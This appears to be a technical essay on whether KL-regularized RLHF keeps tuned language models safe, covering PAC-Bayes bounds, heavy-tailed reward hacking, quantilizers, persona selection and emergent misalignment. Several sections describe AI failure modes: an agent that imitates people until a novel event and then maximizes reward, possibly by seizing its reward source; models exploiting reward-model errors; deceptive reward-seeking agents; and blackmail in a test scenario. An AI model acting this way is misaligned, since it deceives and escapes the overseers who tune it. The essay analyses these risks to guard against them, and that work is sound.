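The best reply is that training is not equally likely to produce A and B. A's description is 20 bits shorter, so A has about a million times as much prior weight as B. Both models have the same loss on the sample, so a learner that drew its model from the Gibbs posterior would choose A about a million times as often.

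B is only one of many possible exceptions, though. A million exceptions of 20 bits each, one for each of a million features, together weigh about as much as A. But only the exceptions that apply to a new prompt matter for that prompt. If it has 1,000 of the million features, and none of them appeared in tuning, the models that make an exception for it weigh about a thousandth as much as A. Tuning data also rule out exceptions based on features they contain, so more varied data leave fewer exceptions. This is a serious reason to expect tuned behaviour to carry over to new prompts.

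To turn it into a guarantee, consider a learner that draws from the prior but keeps only models that make no errors on the sample. Its chance of failing on a new prompt x is

P(fits the tuning data and fails on x) / P(fits the tuning data)

A guarantee would need an upper limit on this ratio, which the PAC-Bayes bound does not provide because x does not appear in it. The training method would also have to favour short descriptions about as strongly as this learner does. The theorem does not require this, so experiments are needed to test whether gradient descent favours them that strongly.

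The intended rule would also have to be the shorter one. Whether it is depends on the base model, because the description covers only the change from that model. If the pretrained network already separates English from other languages cleanly, "refuse dangerous requests in English" might take fewer bits than "refuse dangerous requests in any language". If it were 20 bits shorter, the same argument would favour the wrong rule by a million to one. David, Caillon and Allauzen's results give a reason to take this seriously, because even the ranking of datasets by the file size of their compressed adaptors changed from one base model to another.

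Finally, the number of bits in an exception does not limit how many prompts it affects. A twenty-bit exception might cover one strange string of characters or every prompt that is not in English. To guarantee generalization, one would have to show that the short rules that fit the tuning data fail on only a small share of the prompts the model receives in use. That would require knowing the right behaviour on those prompts, which is the same information that λ requires.

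## Does a cap on output KL keep the model safe when the reward is wrong?

Even if tuned behaviour fails to carry over to new prompts, staying close to the base model might still prevent disasters. If the base model almost never does something terrible, a tuned model with a low output KL should also do it only rarely, even when a flawed reward model gives that behaviour a high score. This limit is provable, but it is weak at the KL values that real tuning reaches.

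### The limit on rare events

Fix a prompt and an event, which can be any set of responses, such as all those that reveal a password. Let p be the event's probability under the base model and q its probability under the tuned model. Then

q ≤ (KL + ln 2) / ln(1/p)

The proof uses the change-of-measure inequality from the PAC-Bayes proof, with responses in place of models:

E_π[ f ] ≤ KL(π ‖ π₀) + ln E_π₀[ exp(f) ]

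Let f be ln(1/p) for responses in the event and 0 for all others. The left side becomes q · ln(1/p). On the right, the average of exp(f) is p · (1/p) + (1 − p) = 2 − p, which is less than 2. Dividing by ln(1/p) gives the result.

If an event has a base probability of one in a million, a cap of 1 nat limits its probability after tuning, q, to 12%, and a cap of 10 nats limits it to 77%. These limits are close to the exact maxima of 9.5% and 76%. One nat is enough to make the event almost 100,000 times as likely. With 10 nats, an event with a base probability of e^(−10), or one in 22,026, can become certain.

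The formula is too loose for very small caps, because the ln 2 term alone contributes 5% in this example. By exact calculation, keeping the one-in-a-million event below one in a thousand requires a cap of 0.006 nats. Teaching a model to refuse 90% of the time instead of 50% takes 0.37 nats, so a 0.006-nat cap would also rule out most useful tuning on the same prompt.

The RLHF penalty is looser still, because it averages the KL over prompts. A model with an average KL of 0.1 nats could have a KL of 10 nats on one prompt in a hundred and zero on the rest.

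### When the base model is only an imitation

The guarantee also depends on p being small. Developers would ideally keep the tuned model close to how people they trust would act, but they only have a base model that has learned to predict what people write. *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2024) argues that using the base model instead makes a KL cap unreliable against a capable optimizer.

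One reason a cap on output KL can fail is that KL divergence does not obey the triangle inequality, so two distributions can both be close to a third and still be infinitely far apart. Suppose trusted people never take some action, and the base model takes it 0.5% of the time. KL(people ‖ base) can then be only 0.005 nats. A tuned model identical to the base model has a KL of zero from it, but KL(tuned ‖ people) is infinite. Pretraining reduces KL(people ‖ base), which penalizes a model heavily for missing things people do but only lightly for adding things they never do.

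Their main theorem concerns an idealized imitator called Solomonoff induction. It considers every program that could have produced the data so far, gives a program of ℓ bits a prior weight of 2^(−ℓ), and updates the weights by Bayes' rule. An agent then maximizes a reward while staying within a KL cap from this imitator for the rest of its life. Let E be an event that has never happened before. Once E happens, some policy earns nearly the maximum reward and has a KL from the imitator of at most

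Δ = K(U) + K(E) + K(target) + d bits

- K(U) is the length of the shortest program that computes the reward.
- K(E) is the length of the shortest program that recognizes the event.
- K(target) is the length of a number that encodes how much reward to aim for.
- d is a constant, the length of the code that searches for good actions.

The proof takes any program that imitates people and adds a clause: if E has happened, stop imitating and search for the actions with the highest reward. The clause adds at most Δ bits, so the new program has at least 2^(−Δ) times the weight of the old one. Both programs make the same predictions until E happens, so data from before E can't change the ratio of their weights. Model B's exception for Welsh prompts went undetected for the same reason. When E happens, programs with the clause hold at least a fraction 2^(−Δ) of the imitator's total weight, so switching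 permanently to the reward-maximizing behaviour adds at most Δ bits of KL.

If Δ were 100 bits, a cap of 69 nats would let the agent permanently stop behaving like a human. Δ does not depend on how long the agent will keep acting. More training data helps only because the simple events it contains are no longer new, and new ones keep occurring, such as a clock reaching a round number. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event yet to occur grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. An agent could imitate people until such an event and save its whole KL budget for afterwards.

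Cohen and colleagues consider nearly maximal reward dangerous in itself, because an agent might get it by seizing control of whatever delivers the reward. But the theorem shows only that a policy with nearly maximal reward can satisfy the KL cap, and a training algorithm might never find such a policy. Real base models are also far from Solomonoff induction, which nobody can compute, and Cohen and colleagues list this difference as the main limitation of their negative result.

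### The teacher that stopped talking

To see whether anything similar happens in practice, they trained an agent to play a teacher in a written conversation with a student, played by the untuned language model Mixtral-8x7B. After each student reply, the agent received a reward between 0 and 1, based on a small sentiment classifier's score of how positive the reply was. Mixtral was also the base model for the KL cap.

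Most RLHF implementations subtract a KL penalty from the reward, but here the agent could not exceed a fixed KL budget for the whole 256-token conversation. The researchers trained three agents with a budget of 20 nats and four with 10 nats, and discarded one of the 10-nat agents because it earned much less reward than the others.

The agents, acting as the teacher, learned to send empty messages because the student tended to reply with empty messages, which the classifier scored as neutral (0.5). Short exchanges also fit more replies into the conversation, and the agents with a 20-nat KL cap switched from double to single line spacing to fit in more. Most of the KL came from the first few empty messages, because after several of them Mixtral also predicted more. The agents with a 10-nat cap followed this strategy only part of the time.

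GPT-3.5-turbo then compared pairs of transcripts.

| Comparison | Judged better | Judged more complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| Base model against 20-nat agent | base, 88.7% | base, 96.0% |
| Base model against 10-nat agent | base, 84.7% | base, 71.0% |
| 10-nat agent against 20-nat agent | 10-nat, 82.3% | 10-nat, 85.7% |

A budget of 20 nats over 256 tokens is less than a tenth of a nat per token, which would look like a tight constraint on a training dashboard. When the researchers doubled the length of the conversation without changing the total budget, the 20-nat agents were silent more often, while the 10-nat agents were silent about as often as before. They recommend that developers watch the total KL, since a model can use some KL to enter a pattern and then continue it with almost no more.

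At a KL of ten nats from Mixtral, the agent could be certain to stay silent only if Mixtral itself did so in at least one conversation in 22,026. Cohen and colleagues doubt that teachers in the training data repeatedly ignore a student even that often. If they are right, the agent was further from real teachers than from Mixtral. They did not search the data, so this is a guess, but it fits the theory that an imitator overestimates the probability of simple behaviours.

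The experiment supports only part of the theory. Silence is simple, but the theorem is about behaviour that is simple because it maximizes reward, and a teacher's silence does no serious harm. There were also few runs, and the judge was a weak model by current standards.

### An imitator that asks for help

Cohen and colleagues propose a different base policy, which Cohen, Hutter and Neel Nanda described in 2022. The policy keeps a set of the most plausible models of the trusted person and gives each action the lowest probability that any of those models assigns it. If three models assign an action 20%, 10% and 0%, the policy gives it 0%. These minimum probabilities usually sum to less than one, and the remainder is the probability that the policy asks the person for help.

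If the set contains the true model of the person, the imitator never gives an action more probability than the person would. Dividing by a smaller number makes the log-ratio larger, so for any tuned policy

KL(tuned ‖ imitator) ≥ KL(tuned ‖ person)

Capping the tuned model's KL from this imitator at 10 nats therefore guarantees that its KL from the person is at most 10 nats, so anything the person would never do remains impossible. The set contains the true model with high probability if the imitator's prior includes that model and the set is wide enough.

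The requests for help also become rare. The sum of their cubed probabilities over an infinite lifetime is finite, so the probability of a request tends to zero, although the total number of requests may still be unlimited.

But nobody knows how to compute this imitator for a language model. Cohen and colleagues suggest that a group of separately trained models might approximate the set. Where a catastrophe is possible, they would not rely on that without strong reason to think the group covered every plausible model. They also expect the method to limit a system that could otherwise far surpass people.

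### Rewards with heavy tails

A KL cap can fail even with a perfect base model. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) writes the learned reward U as the sum of true quality V and an error X, and studies how these vary across the base model's responses. A distribution is heavy-tailed if, as t grows, the probability of a value above t shrinks more slowly than any decaying exponential function of t, as it does for financial returns. Otherwise it is light-tailed.

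If the reward's error is heavy-tailed, a model can get any amount of reward with almost no KL. Suppose the error on a base model's response exceeds t with probability 1/t³. The tuned model copies the base model, except that it raises the share of responses with errors above t to 10/t. This adds more than 10 to the average reward. With t = 1,000, it changes one response in a hundred, and the KL is 0.15 nats. With t = 1,000,000, it changes one in 100,000, and the KL is 0.0003 nats.

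If the probability of an error above t is instead e^(−t), the error is light-tailed. The same two changes then require 9.9 and 10 nats of KL, so aiming for more extreme responses doesn't reduce the KL needed. Kwa and colleagues prove that a KL cap limits how much a light-tailed quantity can rise, and that this limit shrinks to zero as the cap does.

If the reward's error is heavy-tailed and true quality is light-tailed, a model can have an enormous reward, a KL near zero and the same average quality as the base model. The researchers call this "catastrophic Goodhart", after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. "Catastrophic" means that tuning didn't improve average quality. The rare extreme responses could still be dangerous, because the theorem holds whatever they contain. If one response in 100,000 were extreme, a model answering 100 million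 prompts a day would produce a thousand of them daily.

The opposite result holds if the error X is light-tailed and independent of true quality V. The optimum of the RLHF objective reweights each response by exp(U/β), which equals exp(V/β) · exp(X/β). Because X and V are independent, the second factor does not affect the distribution of V, so true quality ends up as high as if the developers had rewarded V itself, though with a larger KL divergence.

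Independence is a strong assumption, and real reward models probably violate it. Kwa and colleagues show that even a mild violation can remove the guarantee. In their example, true quality is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The score is exact for responses more than one standard deviation from the average, and has unbiased normal noise with a standard deviation of 2 for the rest. The highest scores then come almost entirely from responses within one standard deviation of the average whose noise happens to be large and positive. Selecting for still higher scores never raises average quality much above one standard deviation.

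They also measured the tails of the score distributions of two open reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and a smaller one based on Pythia 1.4B. Starling's scores for 16,000 texts written by Llama 7B-chat were roughly normal, and so were the Pythia model's scores for 30,000 strings of random tokens. Starling's scores for random strings were ambiguous. They also searched for token sequences with extreme scores but found none worth exploiting, since using the best one in 1% of responses would require 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the average reward by only about 0.02.

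This is moderately reassuring for those two models, but a sample of 16,000 is too small to show what happens at one in a billion, and light-tailed scores do not quite prove that the errors are light-tailed. A reward with fixed limits, such as pass or fail, rules out this particular failure, but imposing limits can create new errors. For example, a trading agent with a clipped reward would have no reason to prefer a moderate loss to a huge one.

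### How much optimization is too much?

Gao, Schulman and Hilton made the standard measurements of this problem in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges because human labels were too expensive. They trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion weights, on the gold model's preferences. Then they optimized language models against each proxy and tracked the gold model's score.

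The gold score first rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. With d for the square root of the output KL, the gold score fitted one of two curves:

- best-of-n sampling: d · (α − β · d)
- reinforcement learning: d · (α − β · ln d)

Best-of-n sampling draws n responses from an unchanged model and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. The resulting change in true score follows the curve d(α − βd), where d is the square root of the KL and the constants α and β (unrelated to the penalty's β) depend on the proxy. The curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to the starting score at twice that distance, or four times the KL. The researchers chose this form from data with n up to 1,000, about 6 nats, and it then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000, about 10 nats.

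In these experiments, the KL penalty raised the proxy score at a given KL but not the gold score, so its effect was like stopping training early. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings. Reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-n for the same improvement, and they conclude that KL should not be used to compare different methods.

Independent noise in the proxy cannot explain the fall in the gold score. If half of the variance in the proxy score is normally distributed noise, half of any gain in that score is still real, so the gold score should keep rising. Kwa and colleagues suggest that the errors depend on the quality of the response, for example because responses that fool a reward model tend to be bad.

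*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning curve also fits methods that learn from preference data without a separate reward model. In *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025), runs without a reference model over-optimized severely at 2.8 billion weights but not at 1 billion or 6.9 billion, although their KL values were similar. Training with the KL penalty was stable, but the penalty's strength needed careful tuning.

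The most recent scaling law adds the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, model the true rewards of responses as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. With a KL budget of K nats and M comparisons, the average gain in true reward is at most

σ · √( 2 · min{ K, ln(1 + 2pM) } )

where p is now the fraction of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The part with K comes from the same change-of-measure inequality as the limit on rare events. The other part holds because M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, and the model learns nothing about any others.

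On this account, the useful KL budget grows only with the logarithm of the data, so it rises by about 4.6 nats when there are a hundred times as many comparisons. To test this, Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion weights and proxies with up to 4 billion, and varied the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000. For the smallest proxy, the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons explained 99.2% of the variation in the best gold score, and the plain logarithm explained 99.0%. A square-root law explained only 80%, and a linear law 57%. For the two larger proxies, statistical tests also favoured the square root of the logarithm over the plain logarithm when the preference labels contained no noise.

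The curves come from choosing among or reweighting 8,192 sampled responses per prompt, without any reinforcement learning. Best-of-n with 8,192 samples reaches a KL of only 8 nats and cannot select a response too rare to appear in the sample. The curves therefore describe average quality among responses the base model usually produces, whereas the dangers in the two theorems come from responses it rarely produces.

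Recent work has also tried to limit reward hacking by means other than keeping the model close to the base model. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) reports better results than a KL penalty from steering training towards flat regions, where small changes to the weights have little effect. Resetting the reference model during training also led to flatter regions, where the reward model was more accurate, even though resets let a model move further from its start. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) says the KL penalty reduces reward hacking but restricts learning too much, and instead constrains the responses' representations inside the reward model. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, reports that retraining the reward model on fresh human feedback slows over-optimization,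 but that the gains shrink with each round.

### Penalizing χ² instead

KL divergence is a weak constraint because it counts only the logarithm of how much more likely a response has become. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, add a penalty on the χ² divergence, which grows with the ratio itself. Up to constants, it is the square of the coverage factor C in Tang and colleagues' bound for RLHF. The reward-shift error in that bound, C · √L, follows from the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, because C² is the average of (π/π₀)² over the base model's responses and L is the average squared error:

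E_π[ |error| ] = E_π₀[ (π/π₀) · |error| ] ≤ C · √L

If we replace the error with 1 for responses in some event and 0 for all others, the bound becomes q ≤ C · √p, where p is the event's probability under the pretrained model and q is its probability under the tuned model. With C = 10, tuning can raise the probability of a one-in-a-million event to at most 1%.

Huang and colleagues penalize the χ² and KL divergences together. At the exact optimum, the ratio z = π(y)/π₀(y) satisfies

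z + ln z = ( r(y) − Z ) / β

where Z is the same for all responses to a prompt. Since z averages 1 over the base model's responses, some response must have z ≤ 1, and for that response the left side is at most 1. If rewards span a range of R, the left side for any other response is at most 1 + R/β. A ratio above 1 has a positive logarithm, so no ratio can exceed 1 + R/β.

With R = 1 and β = 0.05, that limit is a factor of 21. With the KL penalty alone, the optimum can raise a response's probability by a factor of up to exp(R/β), or 485 million. The smaller limit holds however wrong the reward is, as long as the reward stays within its range. But it restricts good changes as much as bad ones. If the base model refuses a dangerous request once in a thousand times, the tuned model can refuse it at most 2.1% of the time.

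Huang and colleagues turn the penalty into a training method called χPO, a one-line change to direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse responses without a separate reward model. They prove that χPO comes close to the quality of any policy that the base model covers well, with an error that shrinks as

√( C² · ln(M/δ) / n )

Here C is the value for the comparison policy, M is the number of models training could choose from, and n is the number of preference pairs. In one constructed problem, DPO's error shrinks only as 1/ln n, even with the best choice of β.

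The theorem assumes that people's choices follow a standard statistical model and that one of the M models is the ideal optimum. It also includes a factor that grows exponentially with the range of the reward. As in the union bound, ln M is enormous for a neural network. The result therefore shows how errors scale but gives no useful number for a real chatbot.

In a small test on summarizing posts, χPO and DPO performed about equally with a normal penalty and one pass over the data, winning 56.5% and 55.8% of comparisons. With a tenth of the penalty and four passes, χPO still won 51.6%, while DPO won 0.5%. This is good evidence that χPO tolerates a badly chosen penalty, but the test did not measure rare failures.

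### Quantilizers

An older proposal limits the ratio directly. Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), defined a quantilizer as an agent that picks at random from the best-scoring fraction of a base distribution's actions (summarized in MIRI's *New paper*, 2015). A 0.01-quantilizer ranks the base model's responses by reward and samples from the top 1%, keeping their relative probabilities.

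Since the quantilizer discards the rest and rescales, no response becomes more than 1/q times as likely, where q is now the fraction it keeps. Suppose each response y has a hidden cost c(y) ≥ 0 that the reward leaves out. Then

E_quantilizer[ c ] = Σ Q(y) · c(y) ≤ Σ ( π₀(y)/q ) · c(y) = (1/q) · E_π₀[ c ]

A 0.01-quantilizer's expected cost is therefore at most 100 times the base model's, whatever the cost function. If the base model does a million dollars of damage once in a billion responses, its expected cost is a tenth of a cent per response, and the quantilizer's is at most ten cents.

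No other strategy with the same guarantee gets more reward than the quantilizer. If a strategy makes some response more than 100 times as likely as the base model does, all of the hidden harm could come from that response, which would break the limit. The best strategy therefore takes the highest-scoring responses first and raises each to 100 times its base probability until the probabilities add up to 1, as the quantilizer does.

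A 0.01-quantilizer has an output KL of ln 100, or 4.6 nats, and a C of 10. The table shows, for each measure, how likely a one-in-a-million event could become under another model that is just as far from the base model.

| Measure of distance | Value for a 0.01-quantilizer | Highest probability of the event |
|---|---|---|
| Total variation distance | 0.99 | 99% |
| Output KL | 4.6 nats | 38% |
| Coverage factor C | 10 | 1% |
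| Largest probability ratio | 100 | 0.01% |

Capping total variation instead of KL is even worse. Cohen and colleagues prove that under a total variation cap, the only actions that become more likely are those that maximize the reward, even when the base policy perfectly copies a trusted person.

Best-of-n sampling gives nearly the same protection as a quantilizer. It can only select from its n samples, so any event is at most n times as likely as under the base model. With n = 60,000, its KL is 10 nats, but the probability of a one-in-a-million event can rise to at most 6%, compared with 76% for an arbitrary model at the same KL. This difference supports Gao and colleagues' warning against comparing methods by KL.

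The cost bound assumes that whatever the reward omits can only be harmful. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) shows that if the omitted part can be arbitrarily good or bad, only pure imitation has a guarantee. Any other strategy makes some action more likely and another less likely, and the omitted part could make the first terrible and the second wonderful while averaging to zero under the base distribution.

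Carey also tested quantilizers on two simulated control tasks and a pinball game, all with deliberately flawed rewards. The quantilizers did better on the true goal than agents that maximized the flawed reward. But they clearly beat plain imitation on only one task, a hopping robot, and did slightly worse than imitation on the other two. The guarantee applied only to pinball, where the quantilizers were networks trained on the best human games and so only approximated the distribution in the theorem.

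Quantilizers also have trouble with repeated decisions. Suppose a harmful plan takes ten steps in a conversation, and an agent applies a 0.1-quantilizer at each step. Each step can become ten times as likely, so the whole plan can become ten billion times as likely. Choosing the whole conversation at once limits the increase to a factor of ten, but the agent then has to compare complete conversations. A quantilizer can also make the base model's existing bad behaviour more common. If a base model falls into a bad pattern in one conversation in 22,000, a 0.01-quantilizer could do so in one in 220.

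## When several rules fit the tuning data, which one does the model learn?

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes a hypothetical pretrained model that can write as either of two people: Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, who knows about events only up to 2020. Developers tune the model to answer questions well but to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. Tuning could produce a model that writes as an Alice who lies about the Olympics, or one that usually writes as Alice but switches to Bob, who really doesn't know, whenever the Olympics come up. The two models would give the same answers in tuning but could differ a lot on other prompts, since a model that has learned to write as a liar may lie about other things.

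When two rules fit the tuning data equally well, the prior determines which one is favoured, as with the exception for Welsh prompts. Examples on which the rules make different predictions can quickly outweigh the prior. With the log loss and λ = n, the Gibbs posterior follows Bayes' rule. If one rule predicts the right response with certainty and the other gives it a probability of one half, each example doubles the odds in favour of the first rule, so twenty examples are enough to offset prior odds of a million to one against it.

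Without such examples, the prior can overwhelmingly favour one rule. Suppose two changes to the base model fit the data equally well, but one moves the weights half as far as the other, so their parameter KLs are 100 and 400 nats. The prior then favours the smaller change by a factor of e^300, whether or not it is the one the developers wanted.

### Tuning as conditioning

There is some hope that this prior favours the wanted rule, because base models learn from human text, which includes many honest and helpful people. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) treats a pretrained model as a predictor that infers what situation produced the text so far. For example, given the news that Hubinger has left the San Francisco Bay Area, a model with little information about him might infer that he wanted to be near his family, but one that has learned he grew up there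 might infer an earthquake instead.

On this view, a prompt works as evidence, and tuning might work the same way. Hubinger and colleagues' RLHF conditioning hypothesis holds that RLHF produces a model that still predicts text, but under an added condition, such as "the writer is helpful". They worry that RLHF might instead produce an agent that pursues reward.

The idea is easiest to see if we write the base model as a mixture:

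π₀(y | x) = Σ P(c) · π_c(y | x)

Here c is a hidden context, such as who is writing and why, and the sum runs over all contexts. Training on a response y multiplies each P(c) by the probability c gave to y, then rescales. Unlike the formula for the ideal RLHF solution, the mixture links different prompts, because English and Welsh prompts share the same hidden writer. If tuning in English shows that the writer refuses dangerous requests on principle, the writer should refuse them in Welsh too. This might justify step 3 of the argument from closeness, whereas the PAC-Bayes bound does not.

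Korbak and colleagues' Bayesian reading of the KL penalty supports the hypothesis in theory, provided that rewards behave like logarithms of probabilities. Hubinger and colleagues suggest constructing rewards that way. Suppose people judge one response 90% likely to be accurate and another 45%. Using the logarithms of these probabilities as rewards, with β = 1, doubles the odds in favour of the better response, as Bayes' rule requires. If developers instead use 0.90 and 0.45 directly as rewards, with β = 0.05, they multiply the odds by e^9, or about 8,100, which treats a moderate difference in human confidence as overwhelming evidence.

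Even if the hypothesis is true, developers may not know which condition they have added. Rewarding helpfulness could select "this is a very helpful AI", "this is an AI pretending to be helpful" or "the following text is helpful". All three could produce the same responses in tuning, and therefore the same reward and output KL.

### A character for the assistant

Marks and colleagues at Anthropic propose a version of this view in which the hidden context is mainly a character. According to their persona selection model, pretraining teaches a network to simulate many characters, and later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. To predict the effect of a training example, one asks what sort of person would respond that way, because training on it should make the Assistant more like that person.

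Marks and colleagues give several reasons why playing a character should be an easy way to fit the tuning data. The network has already learned to model people pursuing all kinds of goals. Almost all the tuning data are dialogues, and developers reward behaviour that a knowledgeable and decent person could plausibly show. Reusing these models of people should then be easier than learning to act from scratch, much as evolution adapted the same forelimb bones into wings and flippers. The last step is an analogy, and Marks and colleagues say only that deep learning "likely" tends to reuse what has already been learned.

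Berglund and colleagues trained a model on many versions of the statement that an assistant called Pangolin responds in German. The training included no examples of responses in German, but the model responded in German when told to act as Pangolin. Information about a character was enough to change how the model wrote as that character.

Chen and colleagues also found evidence in a model's internal activity, where certain directions correspond to traits such as sycophancy. Both prompts and training shift the model along these directions, as one would expect if training acts like a very long prompt. Lu and colleagues found that a direction associated with being an assistant already exists in the base model, where it seems to represent helpful, professional people. Marks and colleagues acknowledge that such findings could overstate how much tuned models inherit from pretraining, because inherited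 representations may be the ones researchers find easiest to interpret.

### Insecure code

Conditioning on a character can also lead to harmful behaviour. Betley and colleagues (2025) took aligned models and tuned them on examples of an assistant writing code with security vulnerabilities. The tuned models wrote insecure code, as expected, but they also gave toxic and harmful responses to general prompts, an effect called emergent misalignment. According to the summary in *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct. It did not appear after tuning on secure code, or on insecure code presented as educational.

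These controls show that neither tuning on code nor producing insecure code causes the damage by itself. The damage seems to depend on what the code implies about its author. The next table shows how this could work, with invented numbers for three possible characters.

| Character | Weight before tuning | Chance of planting a flaw | Weight after one example | Weight after ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
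| Careful and honest | 97% | 1% | 47% | almost 0% |
| Careless | 2% | 30% | 29% | 1% |
| Malicious | 1% | 50% | 24% | 99% |

Now suppose the user asks for insecure code to use in a lesson, and all three characters would comply 90% of the time. The weights then stay at 97%, 2% and 1% however many examples there are. Developers can use this effect through inoculation prompting, in which they keep the bad examples but change the prompts to request the bad behaviour. Marks and colleagues report that models trained on insecure code this way do not become broadly misaligned.

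The shift in the table, from the original weights to those after ten examples, is a KL of only about 4.5 nats. If that were the whole parameter KL, then with 10,000 examples and 95% confidence it would raise the extra term in McAllester's bound from 0.020 to 0.025. That would be a strong guarantee, but it would cover only how reliably the model reproduces the behaviour in its tuning data, which is writing insecure code.

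Other training data can have similar effects. Models trained to give wrong medical answers behave harmfully in unrelated contexts, and a model trained to use archaic names for birds may state that the United States has 38 states, as it did in the late nineteenth century. *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment in LLMs* (Mushtaq, Ramakrishna and colleagues, 2026) reports emergent misalignment in a model trained to stop refusing requests in a narrow area.

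Wang and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to identify a "toxic persona" feature in GPT-4o that controls emergent misalignment more strongly than the others they found. The model behaved worse when they increased the feature's activity and better when they suppressed it. The feature is also active on quotations from morally questionable characters in pretraining text. This study is the best evidence here for the persona account, because the researchers changed the feature and observed the effect.

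*Re-Emergent Misalignment* suggests another reading in its subtitle, *How Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in LLMs*. The starting models had already been safety-tuned, so training on insecure code may have weakened the effects of that tuning. The two readings are compatible, since the characters a model falls back on could come from pretraining. But if erosion is a large part of the effect, a misaligned model may have moved back towards the pretrained model it came from, and measuring the distance between them would make the change look reassuring.

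### Narrow and broad rules

The models could have fit the tuning data by learning a narrow rule, to plant flaws in code and otherwise behave well. The mixture shows that a strong prior against this rule doesn't fully explain why they didn't learn it. Suppose a character who always plants flaws in code but is otherwise careful and honest has a prior weight of one in a million. That is 10,000 times less than the weight of the malicious character in the table. But the first character predicts each example twice as well, so its weight catches up after 14 examples.

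Exact conditioning on thousands of examples would therefore favour the narrow rule, unless a broadly malicious character would also plant a flaw every time. If such a character exists and has greater prior weight, the narrow rule remains less probable however many examples there are. The broad rule might have more prior weight because the base model already represents malicious people, so tuning could need to do little more than activate that representation. The narrow rule needs the same change and a condition that limits it to code, or else a separate way of producing flawed code.

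Gradient descent may add to this advantage. If the broad change reduces the loss faster for the same movement of the weights, the model will tend to learn it first. Once the loss is close to zero, the gradient is too small to move the model much towards the narrow rule.

As with the Welsh exception, the two rules can rank the other way round on output KL. Suppose the starting model gives a harmful response to an ordinary question once in a thousand times, and the broad rule raises this to 20%. That adds 0.88 nats of KL on each such question. The narrow rule adds none there, so over all prompts it stays closer to the starting model. Developers who want to keep a change narrow should therefore measure the penalty on unrelated prompts as well.

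The same penalty would also limit the spread of good behaviour, such as refusals that would otherwise carry over from English to Welsh. Whether it helps depends on whether the developers want the tuned behaviour to spread.

Removing the bad examples is more direct, but it works less well than one would expect. In *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, Engels and Nanda (2026) studied three traits of a version of Google's Gemini that had been through supervised fine-tuning only: negative emotion, confusion about the date, and blackmail in a contrived test scenario. For the last two, most of the effect came from the teacher model that wrote the demonstrations. They found small sets of prompts where replacing the teacher's responses with another model's removed the trait, but dropping the prompts altogether did not.

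Persona selection could explain this, because the remaining responses would still come from the same author and show traces of the same character. But Engels and Nanda list seven hypotheses, including subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from unrelated data written by a model with the same initial weights. Engels and Nanda do not know which features of the data carry the traits, so a developer who inspects the examples one by one may be unable to tell which rules fit them.

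### Where tuning goes beyond conditioning

Hubinger and colleagues call their hypothesis plausible but uncertain, and describe two ways it could fail. In one, the outcome depends heavily on the order in which a model learns things. A base model contains machinery for predicting people who plan and pursue goals. RLHF might start with the model predicting a helpful person, then strip away everything except the planning machinery, which the model would use to choose its own actions.

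Suppose instead that training finds the simplest solution, whatever route it takes. A prompted model can read its condition from the prompt, but a tuned model has to store the condition in its weights. If it took 500 bits to specify the right sort of helpful character and 100 bits to specify an agent with a simple goal that works out what earns reward, the agent would have a 400-bit advantage. Nobody knows the real numbers, but the example shows that a preference for short descriptions, which give better PAC-Bayes bounds, could favour a deceptive model over an honest one.

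Hubinger and colleagues think the hypothesis is much more likely to hold if the starting point matters. They suggest using a KL penalty, or mixing pretraining with RLHF, to preserve the model's ability to predict text in general. They also point out that tuned models often settle on one successful way of responding and neglect others that are just as good, which exact conditioning would not do.

Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* lists "rich-get-richer dynamics" among its main ideas, and a small calculation shows how they could produce such a collapse. The model in this calculation has three adjustable scores, one for each kind of response. Two kinds earn the full reward and start with probabilities of 9% and 1%, while the third earns nothing. The ideal solution of the RLHF objective keeps the ratio between the two successful kinds at 9 to 1. Plain gradient ascent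 reinforces each kind in proportion to how often it occurs, so the ratio grows to about 240 to 1 by the time 99% of responses earn the reward. Training can therefore exaggerate the prior's preference, which helps if the wanted behaviour was already the more common one.

Marks and colleagues consider the view that tuning is only conditioning "somewhat too strong". In one test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to continue text in which a user offers it a harmless task if a coin lands heads and a harmful one if it lands tails. The continuation was part of the user's text, so the model was not writing as the Assistant. It continued with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Over 50 variants, the base model typically gave the two outcomes about equal probability. If tuning had changed only the Assistant that the model predicts, the tuned model should also have given them about equal probability.

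Tuning also creates some new internal features, which made up fewer than 1% of the features in one study but often relate to refusals and other behaviour that matters for safety. Donoway and colleagues found that small models tuned on hard chess puzzles seemed to learn to solve them from scratch. Marks and colleagues expect longer reinforcement learning to allow more behaviour that does not come from any character, although they did not notice their account getting worse during 2025, when such training grew a great deal.

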